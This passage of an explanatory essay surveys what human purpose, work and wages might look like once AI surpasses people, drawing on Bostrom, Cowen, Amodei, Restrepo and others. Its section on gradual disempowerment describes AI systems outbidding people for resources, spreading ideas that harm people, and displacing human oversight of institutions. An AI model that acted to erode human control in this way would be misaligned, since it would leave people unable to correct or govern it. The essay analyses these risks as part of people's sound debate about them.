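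The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests some models for such a life, including aristocrats, monks, athletes and the retired. They are imperfect models. Aristocrats enjoyed feeling superior to everyone else, which isn't possible for a whole population, and monks usually choose their life because it suits them. Retirement is the most useful comparison because nearly everyone who lives long enough tries it.

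*Deep redundancy* is the condition of people on the fourth rung, where even private effort has no practical point. For example, if tiny robots can condition a person's muscles overnight, she has no health reason to run. She may still enjoy running, but someone who has always hated the gym and went only to keep his heart healthy will stop and lose nothing.

Shopping is a less obvious case, because many people would say they do it for fun. But part of the fun lies in finding the right thing, and if an assistant knew a shopper's taste better than she did, her own search would always turn up something worse. Arena Magazine reports Bostrom's conclusion that many activities people call intrinsically valuable have a large practical component, and lose their appeal when the person's effort no longer helps. Learning would also lose its appeal for anyone who studies only to know things, if machines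 could write the knowledge straight into the brain.

Bostrom's most uncomfortable example is raising children. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he writes that if an AI could be a perfect substitute parent, "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" by doing some of the parenting yourself.

Bostrom compares people to insects, whose hard outer skeletons give their soft insides a shape. In his comparison, necessities such as rent and toothache shape human lives, and nobody knows what people would be like without these necessities. He thinks people might become "contented pleasure blobs", or might find something else to structure their lives.

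### What would still be worth having

The best reason to want such a life may be that it would contain no cancer, hunger or grief. Bostrom's proposals for filling it leave this out, but he told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of these might be reason enough by itself. According to *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, he has since argued in a paper that a small chance of AI killing everyone might be worth accepting, because AI might also free humanity from its "universal death sentence". This bears on whether the exchange would be a good one, but a person who thinks it would be can still ask what would fill the time.

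Pleasure comes first on Bostrom's list. He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they tried some of what a mature technology could offer. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, treats pleasure as a guaranteed minimum, since people who could find nothing else to do would at least be blissfully happy. Technology could also make them feel that their lives were full of meaning. Alexander thinks the real fear is that this feeling would be mistaken, and that pleasure produced this way is a kind of cheating. He reads the rest of Bostrom's list as a series of offers to people with stricter and stricter ideas of what counts as cheating.

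Bostrom's "experience texture", or richness of experience, is meant for people who want their pleasure to be about something. They could delight in beauty or in understanding a truth, as believers have hoped to do in heaven. Over a very long life, they might run out of profound truths that a human can grasp. Bostrom replies that smaller pleasures stay fresh with repetition, so a cup of tea on one's 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

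People could also do things for their own sake, such as dancing or walking the dog. Anyone who also wants something to strive for can adopt what Bostrom calls an *artificial purpose*, a goal chosen for the sake of pursuing it. His example, like many of Suits's, is a game. He stresses that the player has to build the restrictions into the goal. A machine can easily put a ball in eighteen holes, but if a golfer's goal is to do it herself with a club, no machine can do it for her.

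More recently, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked Bostrom how he felt about AI overtaking his talent for writing. Bostrom answered that "all human skills will be surpassed". As a boy, he and his friends made up a new game almost every day, and he now thinks everyone might be like children again. He said AI could help invent the games, but people would have to play them themselves.

### Whether invented goals are arbitrary

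Bostrom admits that artificial purposes are in some sense fake. Nobody needs a golf ball to go in the hole, and a golfer who remembers this may wonder why she should keep playing.

But people can have good reasons for adopting an arbitrary goal. The golfer may want fresh air, an afternoon with her friends and a skill that takes years to refine, and trying to get a ball into eighteen holes gives her all three. Goals also become less arbitrary as people build their lives around them. A man who took up the cello at thirty might just as easily have chosen the oboe, and many useful careers begin just as casually. By fifty the cellist has a quartet, a favourite composer and two decades of practice, and he would lose most of that if he switched instruments.

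This reply explains why a pursuit can matter a great deal to the person who chose it. But other people are still no worse off if he plays badly, so the reply doesn't answer the argument from contribution.

Another objection is that people could always stop, or ask a machine to finish the job. Scott Alexander points out that climbers could already hire a helicopter to the top, yet they are no less proud of having walked up. A biochemist looking for a cure could not refuse a machine's help for the sake of pride, because sick children would suffer. Artificial purposes avoid this problem only as long as nobody else needs the result.

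Danger makes quitting a harder problem. Some people would find climbing Everest meaningless if they could call for rescue at any point. Bostrom briefly suggests setting aside zones without the technology, where a fall can kill. Scott Alexander likes the idea but wonders what should happen to a climber who lies dying and shouts that he has changed his mind. The climber could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then he would have a way out. Without one, other people would have to let him die for his hobby. Societies already face a mild form of this question with solo sailors and free climbers, and they generally try to rescue them.

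Scott Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists knew exactly how genes and training determine strength, a computer could predict every weightlifter's results years ahead. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best one. Officials could require standard bodies, as they now enforce weight classes and ban drugs, but he expects that success would then come mostly from exploiting the definition of a standard body. These would be serious problems for championships and their spectators, but would matter much less to ordinary participants. Most people who enter a marathon know that they will not win, and could predict their own time to within a few minutes.

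### Purposes that only a particular person can fulfil

Bostrom argues that people who want their efforts to matter to somebody else can still achieve this. Suppose Ann cares about what Ben wants, and Ben wants her to do something herself. Ann then has a real purpose that she can't hand to a machine, because Ben wouldn't get what he wanted if she did.

Bostrom concedes that the example is "a bit hokey" when put so baldly. Scott Alexander describes a version in which one person pledges to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, and calls it a little gimmicky. It seems gimmicky because the first person adopts the wish only to give the second something to do. People usually have better reasons for wanting a particular person to do something. A couple who ask an old friend to speak at their wedding want to hear from that friend, and would be disappointed if they learned that an AI had written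 the speech, even if it was very good. Parents keep their child's drawing of them although a machine could produce a better likeness.

In such cases the identity of the person is part of what somebody wants. A patient with a wound wants it clean, and can describe that result without mentioning any nurse. A woman who wants her brother to remember her birthday can't describe what she wants without mentioning him. Several of the oldest human purposes are at least partly of this kind:

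| Purpose | What a machine could provide | What it could not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Advice, jokes, patient listening | The company of this friend |
| Parenthood | Meals, lessons, comfort at night | A bond with the child's own mother or father |
| A promise | The result, such as a repaid debt | The presence of someone who promised to come |
| Worship | Music, sermons, a well-kept building | A believer's own prayer or fast |
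| Tradition | A flawless performance of the steps | The community's own continuation of the custom |

Bostrom argues that if robots performed a people's rituals, however accurately, the people would still have let the tradition lapse. Scott Alexander adds that a robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur in someone's place. An atheist might find a similar purpose in honouring her ancestors. If a hard-working grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfil that hope.

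These purposes are a better reply to the argument from contribution than games are. A woman whose brother forgets her, for example, is worse off, and a machine that sends a card in his name doesn't help.

They depend, however, on people continuing to want one another's company, which isn't guaranteed. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, mentioned a friend who still preferred talking to him about her problems over talking to an AI, but no longer felt that way about some of her other friends. Bostrom wondered whether the belief that human company is better might be a habit of older generations. People may call their brothers less often even though a machine can't become a brother.

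Parenthood raises the same difficulty more sharply, because Bostrom suggests that amateur parents would harm their children. This takes into account the quality of care but not the child's relationship with her parents. If a child benefits from being close to her own parents, a substitute that did everything else perfectly would still deprive her of that benefit. But parents can be close to a child without doing all the work. Rich parents have employed nannies for centuries without ceasing to be parents. Machines could take over most of the hours that raising a child now requires and leave the bond intact, but parenthood would then fill much less of a parent's life.

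Worship has problems of its own. Scott Alexander asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or atone if they could edit out their sinfulness. If a vastly more intelligent being worked out which religion was true, he suspects going to church would feel like filing a tax return. Believers might reply that much of prayer is thanks and praise, and that people in a utopia would have more reason for both than anyone. That is a good answer to the point about unmet needs, but a weaker one for those who value faith because it goes beyond what they can know.

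Bostrom hopes that many more such reasons would emerge, and calls them *quiet values*. He thinks urgent needs now hide subtler reasons for doing things, such as keeping up a custom or giving one's life a beautiful shape, much as sunlight hides the stars. He offers this as a suspicion, and he can't say much about values he believes nobody can yet see clearly. The few he names are already familiar from the lives of people with free time.

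Scott Alexander asks whether anyone in a deep utopia could make a unique contribution, or one that directly affected large numbers of living people. He thinks perhaps not, but adds that most people don't do this now. Apart from her job, a person who looks after her friends, keeps her promises and turns up for the village festival would have much the same claim to be useful as she has today, though inventors and reformers would lose more.

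### Changing people so that they are content

At the highest level, people who missed being useful could have that feeling removed. Many readers find this more disturbing than the boredom it would cure, because it seems to resolve the complaint by changing the person who made it.

Bostrom illustrates the problem with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has rewired his mind to take great delight in carving chair legs, and he still does after making hundreds of thousands of them. He is never bored, but his life is still boring. Bostrom argues that technology can abolish the feeling of boredom more easily than it can abolish boringness, which is a fact about how someone lives.

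A milder example is his own diet. He told Raskin that he eats only "Omnidish", a health food he invented, which most people would probably call disgusting. He thinks the palate adjusts, so he gets about as much pleasure from it as he would from eating at three-star restaurants every day. He may be right about the pleasure, but it doesn't follow that Omnidish is as good as the restaurants' food, and someone who cares about cooking would say he is missing something.

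A change of taste seems harmless, though, when it lets someone appreciate more of what is good. People who learn to enjoy Bach change what pleases them, and nobody calls this cheating, because they come to hear things that were in the music all along. Scott Alexander describes how technology might do the same thing faster by giving everyone the discernment of a great literary critic. He also reports a more dubious proposal, that people who had exhausted all possible art could adjust their standards of what is interesting and carry on. A change that only lowers the standard has the same fault as Peer's delight in chair legs. The two kinds of change will often be hard to tell apart, particularly for the person who has just undergone one.

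A person could be altered so that she no longer minded being useless. If being needed is a real good, the alteration would blind her to a loss. If it only ever seemed good because earlier people died when nobody helped them, the alteration would rid her of a superstition. Bostrom leans towards the second, more hopeful reading. Hammerton explains that Bostrom's own theory of meaning requires a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond it, but people can have such a purpose without producing anything of value. Hammerton thinks the theory deserves a place among its rivals, but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against them.

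The economist Robin Hanson doubts that Bostrom's book reveals much about the future. In a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he writes that Bostrom has described what would satisfy people like himself, whom Hanson calls "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Other cultures have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, and the book contains little about any of these. Hanson expects future values to differ from today's at least as much as the values of those cultures do. He also thinks it unlikely that creatures like present-day humans would stay rich and in control of the world Bostrom describes for long.

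His point about values also counts against the pessimists. If wanting to play golf for a thousand years is a local taste, wanting to be needed at work may be one too. Members of many aristocratic societies thought that working for a living was beneath a gentleman, and would not have understood why anyone should grieve over losing a job.

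## Forecasts of abundance and forecasts of dependence

Aristocrats could look down on working for a living because they owned the land, collected rent from tenants, and in much of Europe controlled the courts that protected their property. A whole population living off machines would be as secure only if it owned the machines or could rely on whoever did. Forecasts of life after AI disagree mainly about how likely that is.

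Novelists had this argument long before AI researchers did. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, music and conversation. When it starts to break down, nobody understands it well enough to repair it. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), the machines work well and keep everyone fed. But engineers and managers run the country, and most men who have lost their jobs must join the army or a corps that patches roads.

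Iain M. Banks was more hopeful in his Culture novels, which began to appear in 1987. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture, nobody needs money, and people spend their long lives on parties, games and love affairs. But they have no power over the Minds, and they live well because Banks made the Minds kind.

### A long period of rebuilding

Cowen expects neither idleness nor servitude for a long time. In his July 2026 talk he mocked the idea that people will sit around playing the flute or petting sheep. AI changes how almost every organisation can work, so people will have to rebuild companies, charities, film studios and governments, which he thinks will be the most ambitious task humanity has ever taken on. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has advertised for one person to do the work of an entire think tank with AI agents.

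Cowen doesn't assume that people will rebuild well. Baron Haussmann tore down much of medieval Paris to build boulevards that many people admire, but Cowen thinks nearly everything built in Buffalo, New York, since the Second World War is ugly. He said he would "run away screaming" if Americans had to rewrite their constitution today.

The work will also be slow, because people are. The United States took about 40 years to make the best use of electricity. Cowen thinks AI will take less time than that, but much longer than the year or two that some people he knows at Anthropic expect. He names several kinds of work that he thinks will grow in the meantime:

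- People will gather data for AI to learn from, and rewrite the laws that leave it locked up in places such as bankrupt companies and dead government databases. Cowen thinks this could become the largest part of the economy after health care.
- People will run many more experiments, and take part in them. He expects regulators to want new drugs and devices tested on humans even when they trust an AI's simulation.
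- Americans and Britons will move abroad to help other countries adopt AI. Peruvians, for example, might want a version that keeps certain things as they are, and would want a human to listen to their concerns.
- People will argue about who should have the final say as AI upsets the balance between national governments, local mayors and AI companies.

The "leisure dividend" would come only afterwards. As an economist, Cowen finds this odd, because people usually spread out their leisure, just as they spread their food over three meals. At 64, he doubts he will see his own share unless AI greatly extends his life.

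Cowen admits that people like him will lose out. AI systems already have more knowledge than scholars, so the rewards of being an intellectual will fall. The few who become well known may matter more than before, but it will be harder to become one of them. Cowen has responded by writing fewer books and appearing in person two and a half times as often as he did before GPT-4 came out. He also worries about the people he calls rule-followers, who go from good schools to lucrative careers in law, finance or consulting. He supposes that two-thirds of them could lose those careers within 20 to 25 years, though he expects them to find lesser jobs.

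Slow rebuilding means a lot of work, but not necessarily for people. The think tank's advertisement was for one person. Cowen concedes that the data gathering might eventually run out. He also expects AI to become better than people at debating legitimacy, but doubts that people will leave the debate to it. So his forecast depends on people insisting on keeping such work for themselves.

Some of the jobs on his list also make little use of skill. Drug trials, for example, need volunteers for their bodies, not their skills. And a lawyer whose career ends at 45 will have plenty to deal with, but being busy is different from having a meaningful life.

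### Meaning without economic value

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers a future in which AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply than people. He thinks it is probably a mistake to call a task meaningless because a machine could do it better. Hardly anyone is the world's best at something, he notes, and few people seem to mind. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, even though someone somewhere is much faster. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be pointless.

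He found the economic question harder. As long as AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, people can do much more of the remaining 10 per cent, and comparative advantage might keep them employed for a while even after that. Eventually, he wrote, AI will be so capable and cheap that comparative advantage will no longer keep people employed, and society will need a new arrangement. That might be a universal basic income, or an economy in which AI systems distribute resources among people according to principles derived from human values. He didn't claim to know which, if either, would work.

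By 2026 Amodei had become gloomier about jobs. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, whose chapter on the economy takes its title from Vonnegut. He argued that farm workers could once move to factories because farm machines covered only a small part of what people can do, whereas AI is acquiring the general abilities people would take to their next job. He repeated his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In May, Lichtenberg wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026) that Amodei was now "changing the narrative". But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei sees a "decent possibility" of lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts.

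His view of meaning has changed less, but he now gives the subject more weight. In the policy essay he calls purpose ultimately more important than income, and says that society has to work it out because policy can't address it directly. Governments can give society more time, for example by insuring workers against a fall in wages or rewarding firms that avoid layoffs.

Amodei's examples from his own life are weak evidence. He swims and plays video games when he isn't running a leading AI company, and he may enjoy these activities partly because they are a break from demanding work.

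Elon Musk goes furthest. At a US–Saudi investment forum in November 2025, he predicted that work would be optional within ten to twenty years, much as growing vegetables is optional for people who can buy them, and that money would eventually stop mattering. He recommended Banks's novels as a picture of such a future. If robots can build more robots, many goods could become very cheap, but work would be optional only for people who could afford those goods without wages. Musk has also spoken of a "universal high income", which a government or the robots' owners would have to be willing to pay.

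### Why governments might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect money to matter more after AI surpasses people. Machines' output will still be finite, so there must be some way to decide who gets it. Money will also buy talent more easily. An investor who wants a brilliant engineer today has to find one, recognise her ability and persuade her to give up whatever she would rather be doing. With enough computing power, the same investor could run another copy of a brilliant AI.

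They predict that things would then go wrong step by step:

1. AI does junior office work more cheaply than graduates, so firms stop hiring them. As it improves, firms lay off more and more senior people.
2. Companies earn their profits from AI, and governments come to rely on taxing those companies instead of people's wages.
3. Educating people and keeping them healthy no longer brings in revenue, so governments have less reason to pay for it.
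4. People without wages have little to bargain with, so they cannot make governments or companies look after them.

Some parents may still want human teachers, but someone must have a reason to fund the schools that employ them. Drago and Laine also expect society to become static, because talented people who start with nothing could no longer rise by being useful. A family might owe its position to an uncle who worked at OpenAI, as noble families once owed theirs to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth.

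They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that leaves many countries poor despite their oil or minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Governments that live off such resources need a few people to extract them, but have little financial reason to educate the rest.

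Oil states differ enormously in how well they provide for their people, which makes the comparison less bleak. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine accept this for oil states but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

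Norway did even better, without a threat of revolt. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and its civil service had little corruption. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

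Norway's example shows that the third step in the chain can fail. A government with less financial reason to look after people may do it anyway, because voters demand it and officials obey the law. The United States and many other rich countries also had elections long before they had AI. But about 70 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, police and army. Every oil state needs people to run it, so none shows what would happen in a country that didn't. Unlike AI, oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

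### Losing influence without anyone taking it

Drago and Laine mostly imagine powerful people who stop caring about everybody else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society even if nobody tried to take it from them, and that the rich could eventually lose it too. They say people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. A commuter can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work.

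| | Why it depends on people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and spend the wages | Income goes to the owners of AI or to AI systems themselves, and firms cater to them |
| State | People pay taxes and serve as officials, soldiers and police | Governments can live on AI profits and use machines that never refuse an order |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and tend to die out if they ruin the communities that hold them | AI systems can create and spread ideas that do people no good |

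Competition would drive the change. A firm that makes its managers check every AI decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals may fear a rival that has replaced them. Healthy parts of society may also fail to correct the others. Governments could restrain companies, for example, but companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to lobby governments and influence public opinion.

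Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live in comfort but have less and less influence. The researchers compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art than ever and share it more widely, while remaining marginal in the countries around them. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, even as the economy grows fast.

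They also object to basic income, the remedy that hopeful writers mention most. Governments that depend on taxes need their citizens to be productive and cooperative, which gives citizens influence over the state. Citizens who lived on government payments instead would lose that influence and become dependent on the state. It might pay generously for decades, but they would have little recourse if it stopped.

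The argument is doubtful where it claims that people would fail to use the votes and laws they start with. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, so that in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise long before they lose them. Expectations can have large effects by themselves, as when a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI.

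This makes a smooth decline less likely without making a good outcome more likely, since a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police sooner. Resistance also works best early, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to resist, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because anyone who evades them gains an advantage. They say nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

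### Votes and shares

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working. Most have no job, yet politicians court them. Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent. Cowen thinks it is a terrible policy but notes that voters love it.

Pensioners, however, have allies that a whole population without work would lack. Younger people still run the country, and they pay for pensions partly because they love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population, and that the social contract may fail if that need disappears.

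Soldiers and officials may do more than factory workers to protect the vote. A president who ignores an election result today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some will refuse. Drago and Laine cite research on how weapons affected who held power in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. A robot army could return power to a few. Amodei therefore proposes that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments should not use fully autonomous ones against their own people. Such rules could keep votes effective even if nobody had a job, provided someone could enforce them against the government that controls the weapons.

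Another reply is to give everyone a share of the machines. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of an advanced model's computing resources to use, sell or give away. Amodei mentions "universal capital accounts" as one way to support people if the demand for labour falls permanently. An owner's income doesn't depend on the government renewing a benefit each year, and a government that seized the shares would anger every voter.

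Shared ownership can still be lost. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who became very rich. A rule against selling would prevent that, but it would not stop the assets from losing importance. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that English landowners began the industrial revolution rich but still lost power to manufacturers. A fund that keeps buying into new industries, as Norway's does, would be safer than a fixed share of today's data centres. But owning shares in a fund doesn't necessarily give people control over what it owns. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that machines will make decisions too quickly for owners to follow, wide ownership would more easily secure people an income than influence over those decisions.

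None of these measures would automatically help people in countries without large AI companies. A Kenyan can't vote in an American election and probably wouldn't receive an American basic income. Cowen imagines Americans moving to Kenya to help people there adopt AI. Drago and Laine fear something closer to a global caste system, in which people's country of birth determines whether they benefit.

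### What the two sides dispute

Hopeful and fearful writers both expect AI to produce great wealth, and most expect it to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Drago and Laine even accept that everyone might live comfortably. Their best case under the intelligence curse is a society like Norway, but richer and more unequal, where people without capital can no longer affect the wider world. The fearful writers can also accept that people could enjoy games, friends and mountains. Bostrom could concentrate on such pleasures because he assumed that humanity had already settled its political quarrels.

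The forecasts of abundance and dependence differ on who will own and control the machines. If only a few people own them, the optional work Musk predicts is a privilege that the owners can withdraw. If people hold secure shares and can still remove their governments, Amodei's hopes look much more reasonable. Amodei doesn't fit neatly on either side, since he is optimistic about purpose but shares the fear that people will lose their economic leverage.

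They also disagree about how long the transition will last. Cowen expects decades of rebuilding, during which people would stay in demand while they wrote new rules, whereas Amodei fears that jobs could disappear faster than workers or legislatures can adapt. Kulveit and colleagues worry about slow change because no single step may seem worth fighting over, and by the time the loss is obvious people may have little left to bargain with. A long transition is therefore safer only if people use the time to secure lasting ownership and political rights, while employers, tax offices and armies still need them.

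## Whether human work keeps a wage when machines can do all of it

Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so it guarantees that people gain something by trading with machines, however good the machines become. It doesn't guarantee that people gain enough to live on, so Amodei's forecast that it will eventually stop protecting jobs is compatible with the principle, though the forecast may sound like a mistake to an economist.

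### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose a robot and a woman can each write reports or cook dinners.

| | Reports in an hour | Dinners in an hour | Reports forgone for one dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Woman | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to cook one dinner, it could write ten reports. If the woman cooks the dinner instead, the robot's owner has ten more reports and gains by giving her fewer than ten. She gains if she gets more than one, because she could have written only one report in that hour. If she gets five, both do better than they would without trading. The same reasoning works for any two producers who give up different amounts of one good to make a unit of another, however far apart their abilities are.

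If there are many robots and some of them have to cook too, competition pushes the price of a dinner to ten reports, the number a robot gives up writing to cook one. If engineers then improve the robots so that each can cook 80 dinners an hour, a robot gives up only 1.25 reports per dinner, and nobody will pay the woman more than that. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking and gains from trade, but an hour of her work buys an eighth of the reports it used to.

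If a person can cook a dinner in an hour, her hour is worth at least one dinner as long as she has a kitchen and ingredients, because she could cook for herself. If the robots' owners outbid her for the farmland needed to grow the ingredients, she may not be able to produce even that. Much of the dispute about wages after AI is over how secure this minimum would be.

### Restrepo's model of labour and compute

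Restrepo builds his model on the idea that either people or computers can do any kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of a particular kind of work that gets done, L is the number of people doing it, Q is the amount of computing resources (compute) used for it, and α is the amount of compute needed to replace one worker. If α is 50, three people and 100 units of compute do as much work as five people.

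In this model, AGI exists once α is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo includes physical work by letting Q stand for energy as well as computing. He includes therapy and nursing on the debatable assumption that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He also assumes that compute grows without limit while the number of people doesn't.

AGI makes it possible to replace everyone, but not necessarily worthwhile, because compute used for one job isn't available for another. To work out which jobs machines would take, Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to grow indefinitely, and its value rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming enormously valuable. He suggests that crafts,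 hospitality, court judgments and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose only people produced energy while AI did everything else. AI's output would keep growing, but the same number of people would produce the same amount of energy. An extra hour of their work would become more valuable, until it was worth more than the compute needed to do the same work. Owners of compute would then gain by using some of it to produce energy.

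This is compatible with comparative advantage, the theory that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Restrepo explains that the theory doesn't require each side to specialise completely, though people often read it that way. A country much larger than its trading partner, as AI would be in this comparison, makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price.

### The ceiling on wages

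Once machines do every kind of bottleneck work, a person's value to an employer is the compute she saves. For workers who compete with machines at their most demanding task, Restrepo's formula is

W = A × CEU

where A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the compute needed to replace a person at whichever of her tasks is hardest to copy. Suppose an electrician can fill in forms, which takes 10 units of compute, or rewire old houses, which takes 1,000. If a unit of compute produces two cents' worth of output an hour, she is worth 20 cents an hour at the forms and $20 an hour at the wiring. She will choose the wiring, but no employer will pay her more than $20, because 1,000 units of compute would do the same job.

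People whose hardest-to-copy work is supplementary may keep that work to themselves, but they earn less than this ceiling. If a potter's wage rose above the cost of the compute that could replace her, somebody would use the compute. People keep such jobs because they work for less than the compute would cost. Restrepo thinks a large part of today's work might survive this way, while compute goes to problems such as fusion energy and asteroid defence. The jobs would be secure, but their pay would not grow as fast as the economy.

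The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, therefore shrinks towards zero. It can be no larger than

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the total compute needed to replace everyone. Restrepo gives a rough sense of scale by using estimates of what a human brain does, which range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. At the upper figure, ten billion people come to 10^28. If machines reached 10^30, the labour share would be at most about 1 per cent. If they reached 10^32, it would be about 0.01 per cent. He cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54.

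Workers can still earn a good wage when their share of total income is tiny. In the model, when machine compute grows from 10^30 to 10^32, the economy becomes about a hundred times larger, and workers can earn exactly what they did before. They might even earn more. In an extension of the model, AI also does the science, and new knowledge makes both people and machines more productive. Wages then keep rising, though more slowly than total output.

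However, the brain figures probably overstate what people would be worth. The ceiling depends on how much compute a machine needs for a task, which may be far less than a brain uses. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a computer does a simple sum in one operation, while a person probably uses the equivalent of billions. If AI were as efficient at law or plumbing, the people who do those jobs would each count for much less than 10^18.

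### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much in the AGI economy as they did before it. The proof is a thought experiment about a zone without AI:

1. Move a representative 1 per cent of the workforce into the zone, where they produce things the way people did before.
2. If output grows in proportion to what goes into it, they produce 1 per cent of what the whole economy used to. In the model all of that went to wages, because there was no compute to pay for.
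3. The rest of the economy loses whatever those workers were adding. In a competitive market, that equals their wages.
4. A competitive economy already arranges its workers so as to produce as much as possible, so the move can't increase total output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least as much outside the zone as they produce inside it.

The argument works like the woman's dinner and has the same weakness. The people in the zone need land, energy and materials. If these are scarce, people have to compete with the AI economy for them and may not be able to produce what they used to. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this problem in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell compares the proof to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, but a very powerful AI might take the wood first.

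Restrepo acknowledges that the proof assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, and people own the land. That offers little reassurance to people who own no land themselves.

The proof also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose heavily while others gain. And it compares the AGI economy with one that had no compute at all, but people today already work with a lot of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might still make workers worse off. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a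 job.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that output would grow in proportion to labour and compute alone, because other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, might run short. Restrepo's equation covers what people enjoy as well as what they produce, and the mix of things people want changes as they become richer. They spend a larger share of their income on health care, entertainment and education, and eventually have enough of some goods.

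### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's model shows how far wages could fall. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by the compute a machine would need to do them. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly difficult tasks. Wages depend on a race between automation, which leaves people with fewer tasks that only they can do, and investment, which gives them more machines to work with.

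In one example, there is ten times as much machinery as labour, and the tasks depend heavily on one another. At first, automation raises wages because workers concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and each hour they spend on those tasks makes a great deal of machinery useful. Wages peak at nearly seven times what they would be without machines, when machines can do about 83 per cent of the tasks. Further automation crowds the whole workforce into the few tasks left, and wages fall by about 85 per cent. They reach their lowest point when machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, even though people are still needed for the rest.

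That example keeps the amount of machinery fixed. Korinek and Suh then let people save and invest, and simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise almost as fast as output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
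| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain out of reach | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the burst scenario because investment eventually catches up and makes human labour scarce again. They don't recover in the two AGI scenarios, however much people save. The economy grows by 18 per cent a year, but a worker earns only what a machine that could replace her would earn its owner. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, this is a little over a third of the starting wage.

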